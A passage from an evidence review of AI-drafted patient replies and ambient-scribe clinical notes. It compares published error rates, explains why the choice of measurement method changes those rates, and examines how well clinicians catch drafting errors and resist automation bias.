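To rate a draft's potential for harm, a doctor predicts what would happen to the patient if a clinician sent it unedited. The outcome depends on things the doctor can't know, such as whether the patient would follow the advice, call again the next day or go to the emergency room anyway. Nobody can check the prediction against a real outcome, because the unedited draft was never sent.

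The rating therefore depends heavily on the rater. In the Mayo study, six clinicians with access to the same records agreed fairly well about empathy (average weighted kappa 0.61) but much less about correctness (0.25), which matters more for safety. Their scores were often only a point apart, but calculating a harm rate requires a cutoff score, and a one-point difference can change whether a draft counts as harmful. The nurse in the group often commented that a draft needed discussion with the treating physician before anyone sent it.

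Raters may agree better on a narrower question, such as whether an answer is safe. In the Hong Kong study, five experts agreed poorly on how clinically useful the answers were (intraclass correlation 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). But an independent assessor's safety classifications of 248 answers matched the panel's consensus almost perfectly (kappa 0.94).

Researchers also define harm differently. According to Hu and colleagues, some ratings of potential harm cover unfriendly or biased wording as well as incorrect content that endangers a patient. The "minimal harm" in the urology study therefore can't be compared directly with the 7.7% in the Mass General Brigham study.

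The harm rate depends just as much on which messages are tested. Every message in the Mass General Brigham experiment came from an invented cancer patient, and the doctors thought the patient was having a severe medical event in 34% or 22% of the assessments with drafts, depending on whether the preprint's text or its table is right. An ordinary inbox also contains refill requests and thank-you notes. If 20% of drafts for urgent messages were dangerous and 2% of the rest, the same model would have a harm rate of 8% on a test set where one message in three was urgent and 2.9% in a clinic where one in 20 was.

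A harm rate for drafts is also hard to interpret without one for the replies patients would otherwise get. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of models that advise on clinical consultations, includes an unusual comparison with doing nothing. Depending on the model, the advice contained potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because it left out something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for even the worst model's advice.

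Patients who write to a clinic usually get a reply from a person eventually, so the more relevant comparison is with clinicians' own replies. Hu and colleagues describe a small study that made this comparison (Tailor and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen retina specialists took part, and GPT-4's answers to 21 common patient questions did about as well as the experts' on safety measures. That is reassuring for common eye questions, but it is little evidence that a drafted reply to a chemotherapy patient with a fever would be safe.

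The Mass General Brigham doctors never rated the replies they had written from scratch. Some of those replies were probably unsafe too, since two doctors answering the same message often disagreed about whether the patient needed urgent care. The 7.7% rate of drafts that could have led to severe harm or death would be alarming if the rate for the doctors' own replies were 1%, but would look like an improvement if it were 10%. Chen and colleagues have published the drafts and the doctors' replies, so another group of oncologists could rate them side by side without knowing which were which.

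## How often are drafted notes wrong, and how seriously?

An August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes found at least one error in 31.3% of drafted notes by a strict count, and in 96.5% of a sample of those notes by a looser count. Other studies report error rates as low as 1.47%, mostly because they count errors per sentence instead of per note.

Researchers can check a drafted note against a transcript of the visit, but they have to decide which differences are errors.

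### An audit of three commercial scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, labelled A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated visits to American clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

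Language models did almost all of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven of those passes each checked for one particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the other checked for anything else. Opus 5 proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. It and a second model, GPT-5.5, then compared each of these with the full transcript, with instructions to reject the candidate if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements, which left 618 candidates.

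Some of the 618 are duplicates, because two searches could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors, though a simpler way of matching duplicates gives 352 to 529. Duplicates don't affect the main result, which is that 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one verified error.

The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. This isn't a fair ranking, because Scribe A received a written transcript and the other two received a recording, so only they could make transcription errors.

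### What the scribes got wrong

A clustering program sorted most of the 618 findings into 17 groups. These are the six largest:

| Type of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medications | 111 | A patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient called John Smith becomes "a 32-year-old woman" |
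| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note gives only the advice that followed |
| Invented dates | 44 | Pain that "started yesterday" begins on August 9, 2026 |
| Examinations that didn't happen | 42 | A note on a telephone call includes a physical examination |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | The clinic has yet to arrange an ECG, but the note records it as performed |

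Some of the medication errors could have been dangerous. A clinician told one patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a false allergy could lead the next doctor to withhold it. The models checking the notes had only the transcript, so the scribe may have picked up a word that the transcript is missing. But that can't explain why, when another patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

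Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The description may have been accurate, but it came from the patient. Fox and colleagues found this problem in ten of the 142 consultations. They don't know how many of the 142 were remote, so they can't say how often it happens in remote consultations.

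Drafts also recorded suggestions as completed actions. One clinician offered a patient a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Another proposed a thumb splint, then immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes recorded that the patient had received the thumb splint.

Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings (77%) as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change the patient's care or safety. Earlier steps had already discarded thousands of candidates as unimportant, so the 77% doesn't apply to all scribe errors.

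### How far to trust the 31.3%

The scribes had no patient records. A scribe built into a hospital's record system would often know the patient's name and sex, and the date of the visit. If a record had prevented every invented identity and date but no other errors, 24.8% of notes would still have contained an error. The scribes filled gaps with specific details instead of marking them as unknown, which could also cause problems elsewhere.

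The error rate depended heavily on the type of simulated consultation. It was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones and 17% for the scenarios that the researchers wrote. The traps planted in the researchers' scenarios therefore didn't inflate the overall rate, which would have been 37% without those scenarios. Real visits are often longer and messier than simulated ones, so the rate in a clinic could be higher.

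Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 verified errors. One of the authors, a physician, agreed with 20 out of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. Both samples also included unlabeled candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 of those to be real errors too. The models may have rejected many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no candidates that the researchers knew to be false.

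The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo makes none of the three scribes, but it stands to benefit if hospitals decide that scribes need more testing. Fox and colleagues published their prompts and all 618 findings but withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms of service. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method more easily than they can check the results.

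### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their method had affected the count. They had Opus 5 again review all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. The notes and transcripts were the same, but the new instruction was to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note enters the record, even a minor or arguable one. The share of candidates the model verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

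| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, plus a third model for disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The measured error rate also depended on which model checked the notes. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in about twice as many notes as Opus 5 did. If Fox and colleagues had relied on GPT-5.5, they might have reported errors in about one note in two.

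The strict instruction gives a rough idea of how often a draft contains an error that is hard to excuse. The looser one is closer to how often a careful clinician would want to change something, and its result isn't far from the 85% of notes that physicians edited at UC Davis. Neither gives the true error rate, so a vendor could honestly advertise that 72% of these notes had no verified errors, and a critic could as honestly say that 96.5% of them needed correcting.

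Scribe companies have found similar effects in studies of their own products. Fox and colleagues cite one in which the share of notes with a flagged problem fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as hallucinations. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. A hospital can't learn much by comparing two vendors' published error rates. It would have to test both products on the same visits, with the same reviewers and instructions.

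### Errors per sentence, per fact and per note

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of simulated primary care visits and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Two doctors reviewed each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support.

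That rate sounds tiny, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

The doctors classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. By the same calculation, about 23% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one major hallucination.

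In practice, errors aren't independent. A scribe that gets the patient's sex wrong may repeat the mistake in every paragraph, and a noisy recording can cause errors throughout a note. This clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer notes. The three-scribe audit shows some clustering. If even the lowest estimate of 265 distinct errors had been scattered randomly over the 565 notes, about 37% of notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did. The 45% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high for a scribe with this error rate.

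The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, some of which went badly. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, a step meant to help. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total across all the experiments. Two of the best versions had only one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product generates notes, and were trying to improve its prompts. Their average is a poor guide to any scribe on sale today because it mixes good and bad prompts and comes from an old model.

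Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, got a much higher figure by checking notes against a list of key facts for each visit. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes in a quiet room. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong in the resulting notes. The error rate was 46.1% for the one free product and averaged about 21% for the four commercial ones.

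These figures seem to contradict one another only because they have different denominators:

| Study | Figure | What the researchers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentences with a hallucination | Sentences in the notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | Relevant sentences left out | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% | Key facts missing or wrong | Key facts the notes should contain |
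| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | Notes with any verified error | Notes |

A scribe could have all four rates at once. Suppose a visit has 60 key facts, and the draft leaves out 14 and gets two wrong. More than a quarter of the key facts are then missing or wrong, but a reviewer who checks only whether each sentence is true will find just two problems.

Estimates of serious errors also vary widely. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 3.0 errors per note with the potential for moderate to severe harm, or about 2.2 excluding the free product. Physicians at UC Davis reported a seriously harmful error in 5.3% of drafts, but they had no list of facts to look for and probably used a higher threshold for serious harm. Anderson and colleagues' recordings also came from a training course for human scribes, so they may have contained more facts worth noting than an ordinary appointment.

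Anderson and colleagues rated only one error as potentially fatal. A clinician planned to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and start an intravenous antibiotic. In the free product's note, the clinician would consider admission, and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. A doctor who had just made that decision would probably notice the mistake, but a nurse or doctor taking over the patient's care might follow the note.

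### Why omissions are harder to see

Most errors in drafted notes are probably omissions. They made up 76.3% of the errors that Anderson and colleagues found, and between 54% and 86% of errors in the human-reviewed audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own.

In the three-scribe audit, the share was only 23.1%, but the method probably explains much of the difference. A reviewer with a list of expected facts will notice every one that is missing. The models in the audit had no such list, and under the strict instruction they accepted just 6.1% of candidate omissions, compared with 24.6% of candidate fabrications. Arguing that a note didn't need to mention something is usually much easier than defending the inclusion of a drug that nobody mentioned. The models also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, even if a clinician might never have looked for it there.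 This was the reason for rejecting ten of the 40 candidate omissions that Fox and colleagues reexamined.

The per-sentence rates also make omissions look rarer than they are. The omission rate (3.45%) is only about twice the hallucination rate (1.47%), but it is a share of transcript sentences rather than note sentences, and transcripts are much longer than notes. On average, each note omitted 3.8 sentences from the transcript and contained 0.4 hallucinated ones. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions), but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

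To find omissions, a clinician has to start from the visit instead of the draft. In the GPT-4 experiments, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29, so the clinician would have to read nearly four times as many sentences. They would also have to decide whether each unrecorded remark mattered, and most don't because a note is supposed to be a summary.

Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. In one of Anderson and colleagues' simulated visits, a pregnant woman mentioned an aspirin allergy, and two of the five scribes left it out. Either note would still have read like a normal account of a pregnancy visit.

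Language models have a similar problem when they check notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs for an LLM judge, a model that reads the transcript and grades the note. They paired flawed notes with clean versions and measured how reliably each judge gave the flawed one a lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

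The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, such as an aspirin allergy, instead of asking generally whether anything was missing. Even so, the more sensitive of two versions of this method caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

### Errors in clinicians' own notes

The three-scribe audit included no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make medical records better or worse. Clinicians' own notes also contain many errors.

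*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of 49 recorded visits to primary care clinics for American veterans. The clinicians had no scribes. Their notes left out most of the issues that patients raised, and nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that weren't in the transcript. Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates are part of the cause, because a template can fill in a normal examination that the clinician never performed. Some of the unsupported observations may have been true, though, since a clinician can notice a swollen ankle without mentioning it aloud.

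The same paper describes an earlier study in which actors with hidden recorders visited 36 physicians unannounced. Over 105 visits, the physicians failed to record 455 findings and falsely recorded 181, or about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false findings per visit. GPT-4's averages were lower, at 3.8 and 0.4, but the researchers used different definitions and cases, and changing the reviewer's instruction can alter the counts by more than this difference.

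In a survey reported in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), one in five patients who had read a note on their visit reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. The true rate may be lower, because only 22% of those invited responded, and patients who had found a mistake may have been more likely to do so. It may also be higher, because patients can't spot every error.

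Comparing AI scribes and clinicians on the same visits is fairer. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how the Veterans Health Administration did this with recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters who didn't know the source of each note scored it from 10 to 50 for qualities such as accuracy and organization. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

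The gap was widest in a visit about back pain, where clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 and the AI scribes' averaged 20.3. Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that this recording had background noise. The gaps were much smaller for chest pain (42.2 and 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 and 32.8). Across all five cases, the scribes trailed clinicians most on thoroughness (HealthDay, 2026), which fits the evidence that their errors are mostly omissions. The Veterans Health Administration's contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to choose a product.

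The clinicians in this comparison had an easier job than usual because they only had to listen and write. In a real clinic, they would also have to examine the patient, decide what to do and see the next patient on time.

AI scribes scored higher than doctors, however, in a study where the doctors also had to run the visit. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, asked two Australian general practitioners to see actors playing patients and type their own notes while four scribes listened. The doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the scribes' averages ranged from 40 to 45. This is weak evidence because there were only four visits and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The raters also disagreed widely, with one giving the doctors' notes an average of 27 and another giving them 46.

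The raters marked the doctors down for hallucinations, but some of these may not have been mistakes. One note recorded a high body mass index, although the conversation covered only the patient's weight. Another entry listed specific blood tests when the doctor had said only "let's get some blood tests done". The doctor could see the patient and knew which tests to order, but the same entries from an AI scribe would have been guesses. Checking both kinds of note against a transcript will therefore tend to overstate the doctors' errors.

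Other comparisons of AI and clinician notes also disagree. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* reports that unreviewed AI notes did better than clinicians' handwritten notes from the same 49 visits at a South African hospital. Asgari and colleagues found that notes clinicians wrote from transcripts had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. But another company's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, reports hallucinations in 31% of its AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

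On this evidence, an unedited draft may be better than the note a rushed doctor would have typed, but worse than one by a clinician with time to concentrate. Hospitals don't plan to file unedited drafts, though, so it would be more useful to compare edited drafts with notes that clinicians write themselves. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there is no current research on the edited notes that would go into patients' charts.

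## Do clinicians catch the errors in drafts?

Clinicians catch some errors in drafts but leave others in the documents they sign. Experiments in India, South Korea and Japan suggest that clinicians who start from a draft usually produce better documents than those who write from scratch. These results don't show whether the clinicians found the drafts' errors, because a good draft can improve the final document even if the clinician barely reads it.

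*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that review protects patients only if reviewers are good at finding errors and actually do the review. Most studies of scribes measure time savings and burnout scores, which don't show whether either is true. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, also warns that people don't always review AI-generated text effectively or consistently.

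### Why review can fail

Kuhn suggested that a fluent draft may not prompt a second look. Raka and colleagues add that writing a note forces a doctor to select and organize information, a step that a doctor reading a draft can skip. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found that none of the studies it covers directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse.

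Serious errors are also fairly rare. At the 5.3% rate that Taylor and colleagues report, a doctor who signs 15 notes a day would see about four seriously wrong drafts among the 75 in a five-day week. A doctor who misses one may never find out, and so may not realize that their checking was poor.

Doctors also check drafts between patients or at the end of a long day. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of drafted letters to cancer patients, notes that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure. Experiments without this pressure may therefore overestimate how well doctors review drafts in practice.

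Memory is a particular problem for drafted notes, because a doctor who reviews a morning visit in the evening may have seen a dozen other patients since. Raka and colleagues cite the "generation effect", the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they read it. Consistent with this, some Toronto physicians had the impression that scribes had weakened their recall. If they were right, scribes weaken the memory that doctors need to check the notes, especially to find omissions.

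### Three ways to answer a cataract question

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third typed instructions for the model to revise the draft. Doctors from the same group then rated their colleagues' answers without knowing which method had produced them.

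| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (24%) | 51 of 144 (35%) |
| Average time, all answers | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time, changed drafts only | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing saved time only because doctors left most drafts unchanged. Changing a draft took about as long as writing an answer themselves. The averages imply that they accepted an unchanged draft after about 21 seconds, which is long enough to read 60 words once but not to check much.

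The doctors found writing from scratch the most mentally and physically demanding method and instructing the model the least, even though instructing took the longest when they used it. In five cases, the model didn't follow the doctor's instructions, such as by deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The screen highlighted each change, which helped doctors notice these mistakes.

Answers that began from a draft got better ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers written from scratch. Length may explain some of this difference, because 90 characters (about 15 words) leaves little room for a warning. Sharma and colleagues planted no errors and don't report ratings of the original drafts, so the study can't show what share of errors the doctors caught.

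Clinicians caught some important errors. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. The doctor who revised the same draft by giving the model instructions told it to remove the sentence, which removed the false statement but also the direct answer to the patient's question. Another doctor objected to advice to fast for six hours before surgery, because patients having local anesthesia need to fast for only two.

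Other advice stayed in although the doctor disagreed with it. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The doctor would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues describe this as automation bias, and another participant worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". But the doctor who left the hair-washing advice had noticed the difference and decided it wasn't worth an edit, so training doctors to spot errors wouldn't change that decision.

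Much of the editing adapted answers to local practice. Doctors changed dollars to rupees, replaced the name of one type of surgery with one more common in India, and added advice to avoid dust. Sharma and colleagues call this a dominant form of editing but don't count it separately. They counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 changes of wording, with local adaptations in all four groups. The prompt didn't mention India, so a better prompt might have made many of these edits unnecessary and left doctors more time to look for medical errors.

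### Discharge notes in Seoul and Kyoto

Two experiments compared unedited drafts, edited drafts and documents that doctors wrote without a draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases from scratch, then took an hour's break and edited drafts for the same cases. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned doctors in Kyoto to edit drafts or write from scratch. The 17 who completed the trial each worked on six simulated eye patients. In both experiments, specialists rated the documents without knowing how each one was produced.

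| Average rating | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, correctness (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Seoul, completeness (out of 5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Kyoto, discharge summary (out of 10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Kyoto, referral letter (out of 10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Editing greatly improved the Kyoto drafts, but it made the Seoul notes more concise and slightly less correct and complete. The Seoul declines in correctness and completeness may not be real. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, and when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, drafts and edited notes differed only in conciseness. The Kyoto drafts probably had more room for improvement because they came from a small model that filled in a fixed template, while the Seoul hospital had trained its model on its own discharge cases. The Kyoto scores are less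 certain because only one specialist rated each case.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 Seoul drafts for errors. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, but the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, and the physicians had already written their own note on the same patient, which gave them an advantage.

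Six of the drafts had omissions. In their handwritten notes on those cases, the physicians had left out the same item 21 times out of 36. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing details weren't very important, which may be right. The overlap also suggests that many physicians wouldn't have thought to restore them. The check didn't cover whether the edited notes included the missing details.

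In both experiments, doctors could compare the draft with a written record. Doctors reviewing an ambient scribe's note often can't, so they probably miss a larger share of errors than the doctors in these experiments did.

### Writing a note before seeing the draft

If an AI draft sways a doctor's judgment, writing something first might help. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at Yale. First-year medical students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote their own notes. Next, 47 of them volunteered to receive an AI scribe's note on the same visit and write a third version, using whatever they wanted from both.

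Raters who didn't know which note was which scored ten parts of each one. Only the scores for the chief complaint, the line stating why the patient came, clearly changed. Students with full marks for it fell from 21 to 16, and those with an unacceptable line rose from three to seven. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which only eight of the 47 AI notes included in that line. Some students had apparently replaced a complete line with the scribe's shorter one, although more than half of the volunteers said the AI note left out important details.

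The decline is probably real, since the missing durations explain it so directly, but it could be due to chance. Even if the AI notes had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual threshold.

Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected the students' reasoning. The trial can't test this because no group saw the AI note first. It also had no planted errors, and nobody scored the AI notes, so the other nine scores may have held steady because the AI notes contained few errors. The students also had up to two days to write each version, which few doctors have in practice.

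Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to defer to it. But a doctor who wrote a full note before opening each draft would lose most of the time the scribe is meant to save.

### Wrong advice in tests of diagnosis

How often doctors accept wrong AI advice is easier to measure when each question has one right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers.

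The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But there were 48 cases in which a physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, and physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. The cited passages seemed to matter a great deal:

| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No passage supported the wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
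| At least one passage supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly vary the quality of the sources. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged the passages too favorably.

Part of this should apply to drafts. Deference could be stronger with drafts, because the physicians in the dermatology study had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and a doctor who opens a draft often hasn't. The finding about sources also suggests a risk with AI scribes that link each sentence of a note to the transcript. A note could list a false aspirin allergy with a link to the moment when the doctor asked about allergies, and a hurried reader might take the link as proof.

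The tasks differ too much in other ways for the percentages to transfer. A doctor reviewing a note has met the patient and usually knows the plan, so a wrong plan may stand out more than a wrong answer about a rare skin disease. But physicians answering the dermatology questions knew they had to judge the AI's answer, while a doctor reviewing a note first has to notice the wrong detail among many correct ones.

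*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

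Bad advice clearly still affected physicians despite the training. But every participant had access to AI, so the gap between the two groups reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of helpful ones. A third group without AI would have separated these effects.

Experience helps clinicians catch errors, but wrong suggestions can still mislead experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

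Doctors deferred less in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which found that they rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Doctors with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three diagnoses 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it.

### Is light editing a good sign?

A doctor who changes little may have good drafts and know where to look. An experienced doctor could read the doses and the plan closely, skim the family history, and correct a single important word. The Seoul experiment gives this view some support, since its physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each edited note and five of the six still removed the invented splint. The unedited drafts there were also about as good as the edited ones, so heavier editing would mostly have wasted time. In the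 cataract study, doctors who edited drafts directly left three-quarters of them unchanged. The answers from direct editing, including the unchanged drafts, still got half as many harmful ratings as answers written from scratch.

High error rates don't refute this view by themselves, because most of the errors that Fox and colleagues found take only a few words to correct. But skimming well takes skill, and the people who gain most from scribes may have the least of it. Raka and colleagues point out that in the study of five academic centers, resident physicians saved 94 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users. Residents may save more time because they write slowly. They are also less likely to know which sentences in a fluent note to check, and the one Seoul physician who left the invented splint in the note was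 the least experienced.

A hospital would again have to compare drafts and signed notes with recordings to distinguish skilled skimming from careless signing. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error, and each doctor edits 30. If the first doctor corrects nine of the errors and the second corrects three, only the first is checking well, even though both have the same editing rate. The second has done no better than if they had corrected the errors in 30 drafts picked at random. The kinds of errors each doctor misses would also help, since a skilled skimmer should mostly miss harmless ones.

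Researchers could measure how many errors clinicians catch by planting some in the drafts. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used a design that would suit drafted notes. Three readers edited AI-drafted chest CT reports, half of which contained one to three planted errors, and an independent radiologist checked the signed reports. To study notes drafted by an AI scribe, researchers could have doctors see actors playing patients, plant both omissions and false statements in the drafts, and vary how long the doctors wait before reviewing them. Raka and colleagues propose similar exercises for trainees, who would also estimate how many errors they had caught. The estimates matter because doctors who don't realize they are missing errors have no reason to review more slowly.

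Planted errors may make doctors more suspicious than usual, especially if half the drafts contain them. Researchers would also have to check ordinary signed notes against recordings, without telling doctors in advance which ones.

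## What would appropriate reliance on a draft mean when there is no single right text?

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance on yes-or-no advice as accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition doesn't fit drafted replies and notes well, because many are partly right and two competent clinicians may write different texts. There is often no single correct version to compare with the draft.

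### Relying on yes-or-no advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the usual definition into a measurement. A person answers a question alone, sees an AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The researchers calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often the person switched to the AI's answer.
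- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often the person kept their own answer.

Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. In an online experiment, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain advice, they scored 30% on AI reliance and 72% on self-reliance. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its advice, AI reliance rose to 39% and self-reliance barely changed. The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues kept 31 of 48 right answers, which is a self-reliance score of 65%.

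How often people override an AI doesn't show how well they tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time, participants overrode its advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants rejected 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

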